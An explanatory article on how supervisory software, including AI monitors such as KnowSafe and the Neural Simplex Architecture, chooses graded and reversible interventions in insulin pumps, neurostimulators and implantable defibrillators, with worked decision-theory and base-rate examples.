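# Graded and reversible interventions by AI systems in safety-critical medical devices

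## Closed-loop medical devices and the software that supervises them

A closed-loop medical device measures a variable in the patient and automatically adjusts treatment in response. The most widely used kind joins a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. More than a million people with diabetes depend on one, according to *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, a tutorial by Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025). Pacemakers, implantable defibrillators, some ventilators and some brain and spinal cord stimulators work on the same principle. Closed-loop devices treat people who are asleep, at work or under anaesthetic, and a faulty reading can lead to the wrong dose before anyone notices.

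Manufacturers can add supervisory software that monitors the device or its controller and can change what the device is allowed to do. If this software detects signs of a fault, a bad reading or an intruder, it can respond in steps. It can take another measurement, require proof of identity before accepting a command, narrow the range of permitted doses, or end automatic control and switch to a simpler mode. Each of these steps carries its own risk because it may hold back treatment the patient needs.

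### Once round the loop

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices in the United States. Its guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), divides such a device into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, which delivers the treatment. The patient's body completes the loop between the actuator and the sensor.

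In an insulin system, the loop starts from a target for blood glucose. A continuous glucose monitor, with a thin filament under the skin, sends a reading every few minutes. The control algorithm calculates the difference between the reading and the target, called the error, and uses it with the record of earlier doses to compute how much insulin to give. The pump delivers the insulin, the patient's glucose falls, and the sensor measures the fall for the next calculation. Meals, exercise and illness also affect glucose, and the same dose can work differently in different patients or in the same patient on different days.

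A closed-loop controller is vulnerable to sensor error because it has only the sensor reading to act on. Suppose the target is 110 milligrams of glucose per decilitre and the sensor reads 50 too high. A controller that works perfectly will bring the reading to 110 and the patient to 60, below the usual threshold of 70 for hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar). Nothing inside the loop reveals the mistake, because the controller computes the difference between the reading and the target, which is zero. The FDA describes a related problem, in which a device can hold a variable so steady that the bedside alarm never sounds and staff miss a deterioration they would have caught without the automation.

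Some loops have no steady target. The RNS System, NeuroPace's implant for epilepsy, records electrical activity in the brain and delivers short bursts of stimulation when a measured feature of the signal crosses a threshold. Control engineers call this bang-bang control because the output is either on or off. A defibrillator's shock is also all-or-nothing, which matters when designing graded responses.

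### The controller and the supervisor

A supervisor has to use information that the controller does not use or cannot evaluate, such as the reading from a second sensor, the battery voltage, the electrical resistance of an electrode, or the time a pump has run at its maximum rate without reaching the target. The FDA describes supervisory layers as software that determines how and when a device switches between automatic, preset and manual modes.

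An AI could serve as either the controller or the supervisor. As the controller, it would compute the dose, and its typical failure would be a wrong dose. As the supervisor, it would judge whether another algorithm that computes the dose is still fit to run, and its typical failures would be needless restrictions and missed hazards. A fixed cap on insulin per hour still applies however strangely an AI controller behaves. When the AI is itself the safeguard, it may recognise patterns that no fixed cap would catch, but engineers then have to verify that safeguard by the same difficult methods as any other learned model.

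Marks and colleagues propose separating the two functions. In their design, a safety layer contains the fallback modes, dose limits, signal checks and alarms, while an "intelligence layer" interprets long-term data and optimises treatment. They argue that AI should remain assistive unless it has been explicitly validated for autonomous control. AI would therefore mostly help with control, while conventional code handled supervision. However, they suggest that AI could also contribute to supervision by analysing recordings from many patients' implants to help engineers design algorithms that warn of hazards. They also claim that the separation would let companies upgrade the AI without disturbing the certification of the base device. The engineering argument does not depend on this advantage, but several of the authors have a commercial interest in the proposal because they work for or hold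 shares in device manufacturers.

### Four tiers, and why "off" is not the safe answer

A tier is one step in a set of responses ordered from least to most disruptive for treatment. The FDA lists dose limits and fallback modes as separate safety features and does not rank them, so the tiers are more a way of arranging familiar measures than an official scheme. They provide options between continuing treatment unchanged and switching the device off. Engineers in other fields can often treat "off" as the safe state, but in medicine a state is safe when its risk is acceptable for the particular patient at that time. Switching off may be too risky for a patient who depends on the device.

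In the mildest tier, the system monitors the patient more closely. Suppose an insulin system registers a sudden drop in glucose at night. The patient's glucose may really be falling, or the reading may be false because the patient is lying on the sensor. If the pump keeps delivering insulin during a real fall, the patient can lose consciousness. A long pause in response to a false reading can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, in a person with type 1 diabetes. Taking another reading takes a few minutes and leaves the treatment unchanged.

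Re-authentication, the next tier, requires a user or connected device to prove its identity again before the medical device accepts a command. Modern insulin systems depend on smartphones and internet services, and the FDA counts cybersecurity threats among the hazards that manufacturers should analyse. A command from a phone for a large dose could kill the patient if an intruder sent it, but if the patient sent it before a meal, refusing it would withhold necessary treatment. Background insulin delivery can continue during the identity check, which makes this tier much less drastic than a shutdown.

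In a restricted mode the device keeps working with fewer functions, tighter dose limits or fewer permitted commands. The RNS System implant, for example, has a standing limit of five consecutive "therapies", of one or two bursts each, for one detected event. Marks and colleagues explain that if the abnormal activity continues after the fifth, the implant withholds stimulation until the detection has ended and a new one occurs. The limit guards against overstimulation, but it works against any patient whose seizure a sixth therapy would have stopped. Devices may need minimum limits as well as maximum ones. The FDA gives the example of a machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas, which should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, about the share in ordinary air.

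The top rung of the ladder is a predefined fallback mode, which a closed-loop device enters when a detected fault stops its automatic control. Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease adjusts its current to a brain signal of about one microvolt, which the heart's electrical activity can easily swamp. If the controller kept following the corrupted signal, it would vary the current for no medical reason, while shutting the device off would end the relief from symptoms. The system may instead default to continuous stimulation, the older form of the therapy. By contrast, several faults in the RNS System lead to a fallback mode with no stimulation.

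A false activation is an intervention by the supervising software when no hazard is present, as when the pump suspends insulin because the patient rolled onto the glucose sensor. Over-intervention means intervening without need, or more strongly than needed, so that the restriction itself does harm. An example is a long suspension when a short one would have been enough, even if glucose really was falling. A missed event is a real hazard to which the system responds too late or not at all. With a given sensor and detection method, lowering the threshold for intervening generally reduces missed events but increases false activations.

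### What can be switched back, and what cannot

Every tier changes a setting, which is reversible in principle, but in practice reversibility depends on who or what has to reverse the change. A patient can suspend the RNS System's treatment with a magnet, and treatment resumes when the magnet is removed. But interference from electrosurgery can trigger a reset that stops both detection and treatment until a clinician reprograms the implant, so the patient may be unprotected while waiting for an appointment.

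Nobody can withdraw insulin or undo a shock once a device has delivered it. Insulin keeps lowering glucose after the pump stops, and the patient can only counter it, for instance by eating sugar. To account for this delay, the FDA advises that the running total used for dose limits include treatment that the device has delivered but the body has not yet responded to. Electrical stimulation is easier to handle in one respect, because the energy reaching the tissue changes as soon as the dose does. But Marks and colleagues caution that symptoms may change much later, and in epilepsy or depression the effect can take weeks or months to appear.

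Withholding treatment also has irreversible effects, and whether it is worse than treating unnecessarily depends on the device. A short pause in insulin is often the less harmful mistake, because the pump can give more later but cannot remove what it has already delivered. For a defibrillator treating ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood, withholding is the worse error. An unnecessary shock is painful and can cause injury, but failing to give a needed one is usually fatal within minutes. A rule such as "when in doubt, withhold" would therefore suit an insulin pump for a short while but be disastrous in a defibrillator.

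Entrance criteria are the conditions under which automatic control may start or resume, and exit criteria are those under which it must end. (The FDA defines them slightly differently, by the information the device needs at the start and gives the user at the end.) A device cannot simply resume where it left off. If a nurse has given a drug by hand while the automatic mode was off, the controller's record of past doses is out of date, so the FDA recommends that the device prompt the user for any such doses before it takes over again.

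### People in the loop and on it

Marks and colleagues distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each action, and a human on the loop, who monitors and can step in. Older stimulators have a human in the loop, because their settings change only when a clinician or patient changes them. With automated stimulators, the clinician is on the loop, setting the limits and then checking logs and alerts. Marks and colleagues insist that automation reduces how often the clinical team interacts with the device but does not change the team's responsibility.

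A supervisory layer that hands control to a person has reached a safe state only if that person is present and still knows what to do. This is demanding because people must stay alert to a system that seldom requires them to act. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, and of skills that fade when a machine makes the routine decisions.

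### How much AI the devices contain today

Public evidence suggests that neurostimulators on sale use very little AI inside the treatment loop. Marks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the available devices had no embedded AI, and neurostimulator approvals since then have not clearly contradicted this. Their statement does not cover insulin pumps, ventilators or defibrillators.

The nearest thing to a counterexample is ECoG Assistant, an AI product for the RNS System. NeuroPace (2026) announced the product's approval in May. It picks out stored brain recordings likely to contain seizures, and was developed on 124,450 recordings labelled by epilepsy specialists. On its *AI ECoG Assistant* page, NeuroPace claims a sensitivity of 93% against the consensus of three specialists but gives no false-positive rate. The tool helps clinicians review records, while the implant's own detector triggers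 stimulation by comparing simple measures of the signal, such as its line length, with thresholds.

Adaptive deep brain stimulation is fully closed-loop, and the FDA approved Medtronic's version in February 2025 (Axios, *FDA OKs adaptive brain pacemaker for Parkinson's treatment*, 2025). The controllers in its pivotal trial adjusted stimulation by comparing the strength of a brain rhythm with one or two thresholds. The NIH BRAIN Initiative describes automatic adjustment by AI as future research in *BRAIN Initiative Research Leads to FDA Approval of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*.

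Nevro calls its approved spinal cord stimulator the first "AI-based" one, according to Xtalks' *Nevro’s AI-Based Spinal Cord Stimulation Device for Chronic Pain Receives FDA Approval*. This marketing label could mean that the learning takes place in outside software that works on patient data, which is compatible with the statement by Marks and colleagues. It could also mean that a learned model in the implant sets the current, which would contradict their statement.

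Nia Therapeutics is developing an implant for memory loss after brain injury that is a clear case of AI as controller, but it is not yet on the market. Machine-learning classifiers, trained on each patient's own brain signals, choose when to stimulate. In 2026 the FDA gave the implant a "breakthrough" designation, which brings closer contact with the agency and faster review but is not an approval. The company was then still preparing its application for the device's first human study. *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026) describes an implant, approved in China in March 2026, that decodes brain signals to drive a robotic glove. Whatever kind of decoder it uses, that implant controls hand movement rather than the dose of a treatment.

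The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list in September 2026, none of them using generative AI. Most are in radiology, as MedTech Dive notes, where software reads images and delivers no treatment, so most are not closed-loop devices. The FDA cautions that the list is not exhaustive, so the absence of a pump or defibrillator would be little evidence that the device doesn't use AI. Much of the evidence on graded responses comes from thresholds, timers and fixed rules, and applying it to an AI supervisor is an inference.

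Regulation has a similar gap. The FDA says its 2023 guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and advises manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency directly. In one passage, the FDA does ask manufacturers to describe the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA says further considerations outside its scope may apply to implants such as pacemakers and neurostimulators.

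Two newer FDA documents cover AI in device software generally. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final since August 2025, covers plans in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will modify its AI software after approval. The broader *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued in January 2025, was still a draft marked "not for implementation" in July 2026. The FDA has put the final version on its guidance agenda's B-list, which it works through as resources permit.

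## How a supervisory layer chooses a response

At each check, supervisory software either lets the controller continue or moves to one of the intervention tiers, usually on weak evidence. The classic design has only two settings, a sophisticated controller and a simple one, and many later designs build on it.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for running an advanced controller that performs well but that engineers cannot fully verify. The architecture adds a baseline controller, which is crude but simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system safe. A decision module, which engineers also certify in advance, passes on the advanced controller's commands until one would put the system in a state from which the baseline controller could not recover it. The module then discards that command and switches control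 to the baseline controller.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the switching rule with a small wheeled robot whose baseline controller starts by braking as hard as it can. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the robot needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 20 centimetres at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. A state counts as recoverable if every obstacle is farther away than the braking distance plus a margin, because braking will then still prevent a collision. Every tenth of a second, the decision module simulates the next step under the proposed command and switches to the baseline controller if the resulting state would not be recoverable.

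The module predicts one step ahead and compares the result with a boundary that engineers worked out beforehand. Because it doesn't have to evaluate the advanced controller's plan or diagnose its mistake, a small certified program can supervise a large uncertified one. The module also interferes little, because it waits until the last moment when intervention is still certain to work. The drawback is that safety depends entirely on the prediction being right and the baseline controller being safe. For an insulin pump, that baseline can't simply be to stop the device, because a pump, unlike a robot, doesn't stay safe indefinitely when stopped.

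### Switching back: the Neural Simplex Architecture

In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller stays in charge until a person re-enables the advanced one. If an insulin pump stops at midnight under this design, a person with type 1 diabetes could go the night without insulin. The Neural Simplex Architecture adds an automatic return to the advanced controller and a way to correct that controller before it takes over again.

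The advanced controller here is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with numerical rewards. While the baseline controller is running the device, the network keeps computing commands, but the device does not carry them out. The software simulates what each command would have done, heavily penalises the network for any that would have led to an unrecoverable state, and updates it.

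Phan and colleagues tested the design on a simulated artificial pancreas, the research name for a closed-loop insulin system. Three equations model the patient's insulin under the skin, insulin in the blood and glucose. The controller is meant to keep glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre, or roughly 72 to 198 milligrams per decilitre. It cannot take insulin back, so its strongest protection against an overdose is to stop the pump, and the baseline controller does this. A state is recoverable if glucose would never fall below 4 if the pump stayed off. The software checks this by simulating the patient with the pump off until glucose reaches its lowest point and begins to rise. The equations include insulin that the pump has delivered but the body has not yet used, so a dose can make the state unrecoverable even while the glucose reading is normal.

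Control returns to the network only if a simulation of its next ten steps triggers no new switch. This test is stricter than checking that the original reason for switching has gone, and it prevents control from switching back and forth repeatedly. For the robot, a simpler rule serves the same purpose. The network resumes control only when the robot is far enough from the switching boundary. The researchers found that the exact number of steps or distance made little difference.

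The researchers deliberately undertrained the initial network so that it would make mistakes. In 10,000 simulated runs, the decision module intervened in 250 of the first 400 and in none after that. The researchers then ran the original and retrained networks unsupervised from the same 1,000 starting points. The original reached an unrecoverable state every time, and the retrained network never did. The retrained network's total reward was 2.9 times as high, mostly because its runs lasted the full 500 steps, while the original's ended after 217 on average. Reward per step rose by only about a quarter.

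The simulated patient was easy to treat because it eats nothing and follows the equations exactly, and both controllers receive the true insulin level in the blood, which a real device has to estimate. The guarantee for the "verified" baseline also covers only low glucose, one of the two main hazards. Nothing in the switching rule stops glucose from rising while the pump is off. The return to automatic control is therefore part of an insulin pump's safety case, and a real device would need clinical criteria for it as well as a simulation.

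The same paper reports an experiment that trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart. In one version, the software replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one, and the network learned only from the replacements. When the researchers then removed the supervision, the network produced unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 tests. Networks penalized for their own bad commands produced none. A supervisor that corrects an AI controller during training without penalizing its errors may therefore produce a controller that depends on the supervisor.

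### Monitors that forecast a hazard

The Simplex rule checks one step ahead and acts at the last safe moment. Glucose changes slowly enough for a monitor to predict much further ahead, which leaves time for a gentler correction. Homa Alemzadeh's group at the University of Virginia has built and tested several such monitors for insulin systems.

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor placed between the controller and the pump. The monitor uses glucose readings and pump commands to calculate the current glucose, the insulin still active in the body (insulin on board), and how fast each is changing. Twelve rules define which commands are unsafe in which circumstances. For example, if glucose is above target and rising while insulin on board is low and falling, the controller must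 not reduce the dose. The same reduction might be correct an hour later, so a fixed dose limit could not replace this rule. Experts write the form of the rules, and an algorithm uses simulated faults to learn the thresholds for each patient, such as how little insulin counts as "low".

The tests used two insulin controllers, each with its own patient simulator and ten virtual patients. In 8,820 simulated nights per simulator, the researchers froze readings, forced doses to zero or to the maximum, and added errors to the controller's variables. Glucose then reached dangerous levels in 34% of nights in the first simulator and 39% in the second. In the first, the hazard appeared about three hours after the fault, on average.

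The monitor's false-alarm rate per reading was about 1% or less, and its miss rate per reading was 2% or less. The false-alarm rate per night was 12% in one simulator and 10% in the other. Each night contains 150 readings, so a low error rate per reading can still disturb about one night in ten.

Zhou and colleagues then let the monitors adjust insulin delivery, stopping it when they forecast low glucose and giving a fixed maximum dose when they forecast high glucose. Their rule-based monitor prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones through false alarms. A decision tree, a standard machine-learning method, warned about 40 minutes earlier on average but prevented only 40% of the hazards and caused 227 new ones. The earlier warnings did not make up for the false alarms, because a large dose of insulin is dangerous when glucose is not about to rise.

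Fitting the monitor to the individual mattered too. For three example patients, using thresholds learned from other patients' data raised the miss rate from 0–2% to 21–28% and barely changed the number of false alarms.

The group's later system, *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), uses neural networks for the forecast and the correction, so here the AI is the supervisor. The strength of its response depends on how much time is left before the predicted hazard. *KnowSafe* combines a forecast of the next two hours with a more accurate one of the next 30 minutes. If the long forecast shows a hazard, the software plans a smooth return to the target range, with limits on how fast glucose may change. If only the short forecast shows it, the software relaxes those limits and corrects faster.

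KnowSafe prevented the hazard in 92.8% of 6,545 simulated nights that had ended in one without supervision, compared with 50.9% for a version with fixed rules and 52.7% for a version with neural networks but no medical rules. In 11,095 nights without a hazard, KnowSafe intervened needlessly in 5.4% and caused no new hazards. One of the comparison methods, adapted from drone control, intervened in 96.9% of those nights and caused a hazard in 21.3%. The short forecast missed no hazards, so the 7.2% that KnowSafe failed to prevent were detected but not treated well enough.

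These rates would probably be worse in patients. The short forecast was off by 0.38 milligrams per decilitre in one simulator and 2.85 in the other, but on recordings from real patients KnowSafe's forecasts were off by 6.35 and 7.69. Those recordings contain too few hazards to test anything beyond the forecast. Zhou and colleagues also assume in their main tests that the sensor data are sound. When they attacked the simulated sensor and the software had to reconstruct glucose from earlier readings, the success rate dropped to 88.7% and the share of nights with glucose below 70 rose from 0.7% to 3.5%.

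In newer work on learned monitors, *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a learned controller whose proposed doses must each pass a "conformal" check before going ahead. Such a check generally applies a safety margin based on the size of past forecast errors. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that forecasts glucose for several candidate doses, each combined with different possible meals. It penalises a dose if the forecast crosses limits set tighter than 70 and 180. The tighter limits allow for forecasting errors, but they also rule out some doses that would have been harmless.

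*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) deals with a more ordinary failure, in which a patient eats without announcing the meal to the controller. The proposed monitor looks for signs of the meal and raises an alert. The device has no fault in this case, so asking the patient is probably the best response.

### How likely must a fault be?

Most of this research is about detecting problems. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* (Xu and Li, 2026), which covers attacks on connected sensors in general, found that studies rarely analyse how a detection score should trigger a response or how the response affects the service. A little decision theory fills part of that gap.

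Let p be the probability that a fault is present, given everything measured so far. Let B be the benefit of a tier if the fault is real, and C the cost of that tier if there is no fault. Both compare the tier with doing nothing, in the same units of harm to the patient. With probability p the tier gains B, and with probability 1 − p it loses C, so its expected value is

pB − (1 − p)C.

This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

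p > C / (B + C).

The threshold for using a tier depends only on the ratio of the harm a needless activation does to the harm a justified one prevents. If that ratio is 1 to 10, the tier is worth using once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If the two harms are equal, p has to exceed 50%. A gentle tier should therefore have a low threshold even when its benefit is modest.

With several tiers, the supervisory layer has to compare each tier with the others as well as with doing nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mild tier, such as a temporary cap on doses, has a benefit of 4 and a harm of 0.2, while a severe tier, such as ending automatic control, has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 10. The mild tier beats doing nothing above a probability of 0.2/(4 + 0.2), or about 5%. The severe tier beats doing nothing above 50%, but its extra benefit over the mild tier is 6 and its extra harm is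 9.8. By the same formula, it beats the mild tier only above 9.8/(6 + 9.8), or about 62%. The mild tier is therefore best between about 5% and 62%. A designer who compared the severe tier only with doing nothing would use it too early, between 50% and 62%.

The formula needs a probability, but many monitors output only "safe" or "unsafe". Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) train monitors for autonomous systems that estimate risk instead, which is closer to what a tiered design needs, in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. Setting B and C is harder, because they put a night of high glucose, a seizure from low glucose and a patient's lost sleep on one scale. The right values differ between patients and times of day. They also change with delay, because the benefit of stopping an overdose shrinks as the pump delivers more of it. The formula can't supply these judgements,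 but writing them down at least lets others challenge them.

### Base rates

The probability p of a fault after an alarm is often far lower than the test's accuracy suggests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 checks has a fault. The test detects 99% of faults (its sensitivity) and gives no alarm in 99% of fault-free checks (its specificity).

In 100,000 checks, the test detects 99 of the 100 faults and raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 checks. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so p, the probability of a fault, is about 9% after one alarm. That is high enough for the mild tier but far too low for the severe one.

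Suppose a second, independent test with the same accuracy checks each alarm. It confirms 98 of the 99 real faults and only about 10 of the 999 false alarms. After two alarms, p is 98/108, or about 91%, so the severe tier is the better choice. The mild tier protects the patient until the second result arrives.

| Evidence | Probability of a fault | Value of mild tier | Value of severe tier | Best choice |
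|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 0.1% | −0.20 | −9.98 | Do nothing |
| One alarm | 9% | +0.18 | −8.20 | Mild tier |
| Two alarms, half of the false ones shared | 16% | +0.48 | −6.75 | Mild tier |
| Two independent alarms | 91% | +3.61 | +8.15 | Severe tier |

Many insulin systems take a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day, compared with one real fault every three or four days. A device that shut down automatic control at every alarm would be close to useless.

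Researchers injected faults into the KnowSafe tests, so more than a third of the simulated nights contained a hazard. If the system activated in all 6,545 of those nights, and needlessly in 5.4% of the other 11,095, about 92% of its activations were justified. If a dangerous controller fault instead occurred on one night in 1,000, and the error rates stayed the same, there would be 54 needless activations for every justified one, and p after an activation would be under 2%. By the threshold formula, automatic correction would still be worthwhile if a needless activation did less than 1/54 of the harm that a justified one prevents. KnowSafe's record of causing no new hazards in simulation therefore matters more than its low false-alarm rate, but KnowSafe has not yet been tested in patients.

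Learned monitors also have trouble when faults are rare. When Zhou and colleagues ran their 2021 monitors on simulations with no injected faults, the overall accuracy score fell by at least 49% for the machine-learning versions, compared with 4% for the rule-based monitor. Training on data full of faults can make a model predict them too often, which matters because a device operates normally nearly all the time.

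### Alarms with a common cause

The jump from 9% to 91% depends on the second test making its mistakes independently of the first. Tests that share a sensor, power supply or software will often be wrong together. Suppose the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms and is otherwise independent. About 500 of the 999 false alarms then recur, and about 5 of the rest are repeated by chance. Both tests now raise an alarm in roughly 600 cases, of which 98 are real faults, so p is only about 16%. The second test still has 99% sensitivity and specificity on its own, so the problem would not show up in its data sheet.

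If a patient is lying on a glucose sensor that takes twelve readings an hour, the pressure alone can cause twelve alarms. A finger-prick measurement would be much stronger evidence than a thirteenth sensor reading, because pressure on the sensor does not affect it. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that duplicate components can share a vulnerability. The designer should therefore choose a second measurement that fails in different ways from the first, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

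A deliberate attack makes independence even harder to assume, because an intruder who understands both tests can try to deceive them together. Xu and Li note that some attackers target the response itself, for instance by flooding a system with alerts. If a supervisor shuts down treatment after two alarms, an intruder can stop treatment by triggering both. The fault in such a case is real, but the severe tier is what the attacker wants, and its benefit B may be zero or negative.

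### Persistence rules

A persistence rule requires k alarms in the last n checks before the software moves to a tier. In the invented example, requiring two alarms in a row would cut false activations from three a day to about one every five weeks, if successive errors were independent. It would catch 98% of faults within two checks. A single missed reading resets the count, so designers may prefer a looser rule, such as two alarms in three checks. That rule would catch more than 99.9% of faults within three checks, but would cause a false activation about every two and a half weeks.

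Those figures no longer hold when false alarms persist. If half of them carry over to the next check, two false alarms in a row will occur about 1.4 times a day. Raising k helps against brief disturbances, but it does little against a sensor that gives wrong readings all night.

The rule also delays the response. With a reading every five minutes, waiting for k alarms in a row adds at least (k − 1) × 5 minutes, so requiring three adds at least ten minutes. That delay matters little when a hazard takes three hours to develop, but an implantable defibrillator has only seconds to respond. Designers can limit the effect of the delay by requiring consecutive alarms only for the severe tier and letting a single alarm trigger the mild one.

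A related method adds up the size of the errors instead of counting alarms. In the sensor-attack test of KnowSafe, the software predicted each glucose reading and compared it with the reading that arrived. After every check it updated a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + error − b).

The allowance b absorbs ordinary noise, and the software raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Engineers call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If b is 2 and the threshold is 20, a steady error of 7 adds 5 at each check and triggers the alarm at the fifth check, while a steady error of 13 adds 11 and triggers it at the second. A single error of 15 adds 13, and the total then falls without triggering the alarm. The software thus responds quickly to large errors but responds to small ones only if they persist. Zhou and colleagues found that the method detected all their simulated attacks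 if they set the threshold low enough, but waiting for detection left less time to correct glucose.

### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

If the software enters a tier at a probability of 62% and leaves it at the same value, small fluctuations will switch it back and forth. Each switch may trigger an alert, change the dose or lose the controller's record, and the formula so far does not include these effects. Suppose each switch carries a penalty of 2 units in the invented example. Looking only one check ahead, the software should then move from the mild tier to the severe one when the severe tier is better by more than 2 units, which happens above about 75%. It should move back when the severe tier is worse by more than 2 units, which happens below about 49%. Between these two values, it should stay in its current tier. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and household thermostats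 use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every minute.

Neural Simplex achieves the same effect with its stricter condition for returning control. KnowSafe begins a correction when forecast glucose leaves the range of 70 to 180, but considers it complete only when measured glucose is back between 120 and 150.

In the worked example, a gap between the probabilities for entering and leaving a tier would not be enough. The tests are so accurate that one clear result after two alarms takes p from 91% back to 9%, so an intermittent fault would switch the device between tiers at almost every check. Requiring three clear results in a row before leaving a tier would prevent this, but it would also keep a healthy controller restricted for ten minutes longer than requiring one. That delay hardly matters for a dose cap, but a stopped pump leaves the patient without insulin for those ten minutes,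 and for much longer if a faulty sensor prevents clear results. Tiers that withhold more therefore have a greater need for a time limit that does not depend on the monitor's readings. KnowSafe ends a correction when the time it has calculated for avoiding the hazard runs out, and alerts the patient or physician if glucose is still outside the target range.

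## Measuring again and trying a milder treatment first: implantable defibrillators

The insulin monitors described so far were tested against faults in simulation. The evidence from implantable defibrillators is firmer because researchers have randomly assigned thousands of patients to devices that wait longer before treating or try a milder treatment before a shock. The defibrillators in those trials followed fixed, conventional rules, and they escalated treatment, whereas a supervisory layer escalates restrictions. Applying the results to an AI supervisor therefore takes some inference. Still, the designers of both must decide how much evidence a device should gather before it does something drastic.

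An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart for two rhythms that start in the ventricles, its lower chambers. In the first, ventricular tachycardia, the ventricles beat too fast but usually regularly. The tachycardia may stop after a few seconds, make the patient faint, or turn into the second rhythm, ventricular fibrillation. Most patients in the trials received an ICD for primary prevention, meaning they were at high risk but had never had a sustained ventricular arrhythmia. Secondary prevention is for people who have already survived one.

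### One episode, second by second

The device first measures the time between heartbeats, which is 300 milliseconds at 200 beats per minute. One short interval means little, so the device counts how many recent intervals are short. The older standard setting requires 18 of the last 24 to be short, which is a persistence rule with k = 18 and n = 24. Doctors divide the fast rates into zones, each with its own delay and treatment.

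Heart rate alone can't separate a dangerous rhythm from a harmless one. Someone running for a bus may reach 170 beats per minute, and atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers, can make the ventricles beat even faster. The device therefore applies discriminators, which are rules about how suddenly the rate rose, how regular the intervals between beats are, and whether the electrical signal has changed shape. Some devices have a second lead in the upper chambers and compare the timing of beats there with those in the ventricles. Doctors often turn the discriminators off at the highest rates, because wrongly withholding a shock there could kill the patient. In PREPARE, a study described in *State of the art of ICD programming*, discriminators applied only up to 200 beats per minute.

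If the rhythm still looks dangerous, the device waits, since many arrhythmias stop on their own. It may then try antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small electrical pulses slightly faster than the arrhythmia. In many ventricular tachycardias, a wave of excitation circles a scar. A well-timed pulse excites the tissue ahead of the wave, which then reaches cells that cannot fire again yet and dies out. A common burst has eight pulses, spaced at 88% of the arrhythmia's interval between beats. At 200 beats per minute, that is a pulse every 264 milliseconds, and the burst lasts about two seconds. Pacing is painless for most patients, but it seldom helps in fibrillation, which has no single circuit to interrupt.

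A shock needs more energy than the battery can release at once, so the device first charges a capacitor. It keeps monitoring the heart rhythm during and after charging. If the rhythm has returned to normal, the device discards the charge, and the patient may never know. After this reconfirmation, the device can no longer cancel the shock, although some wearable defibrillators also let the wearer stop it. After a shock, the device checks the rhythm and shocks again if necessary. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, a registry of a newer device whose lead lies outside the heart, recorded 61 episodes that were ended by shocks, 57 of them by one shock and the other four by two or three.

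The timings below are in seconds and come from Boston Scientific's *Assessment of primary prevention patients receiving an ICD* (2024), the manufacturer's presentation of the APPRAISE ATP trial.

| Step | 200–249 beats per minute, pacing first | 200–249 beats per minute, shock only | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting period | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Pacing burst | 3 | – | – |
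| Charging | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total before a shock | 27 | 24 | 17 |

Between 170 and 199 beats per minute, the devices in this trial only recorded the rhythm. The faster the rhythm, the less evidence the device collects before it acts, because a very fast rhythm is more likely to be fibrillation and more dangerous to leave untreated.

### Inappropriate shocks

An inappropriate shock is the defibrillator's version of a false activation, a shock for something other than a ventricular arrhythmia. A shock for a real ventricular tachycardia that would have stopped a few seconds later counts as "appropriate" in the statistics, but it is still over-intervention.

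Fast rhythms that start above the ventricles cause most inappropriate shocks. In the MADIT II trial, such rhythms, including atrial fibrillation, accounted for more than 80% of them, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. At the two hospitals in *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection*, a 2025 study, they accounted for all the inappropriate treatments. The most common type there had exactly one upper-chamber beat for each ventricular beat. Because the beat counts are equal, a device that compares the two chambers can only use finer details of timing or signal shape to tell where the rhythm started.

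The remaining causes are sensing errors. The device may count the T wave, the electrical recovery after each beat, as another beat, which doubles the apparent rate. A damaged lead may also produce noise. Engineers can't simply make the device less sensitive, because fibrillation produces small, irregular signals that it has to detect.

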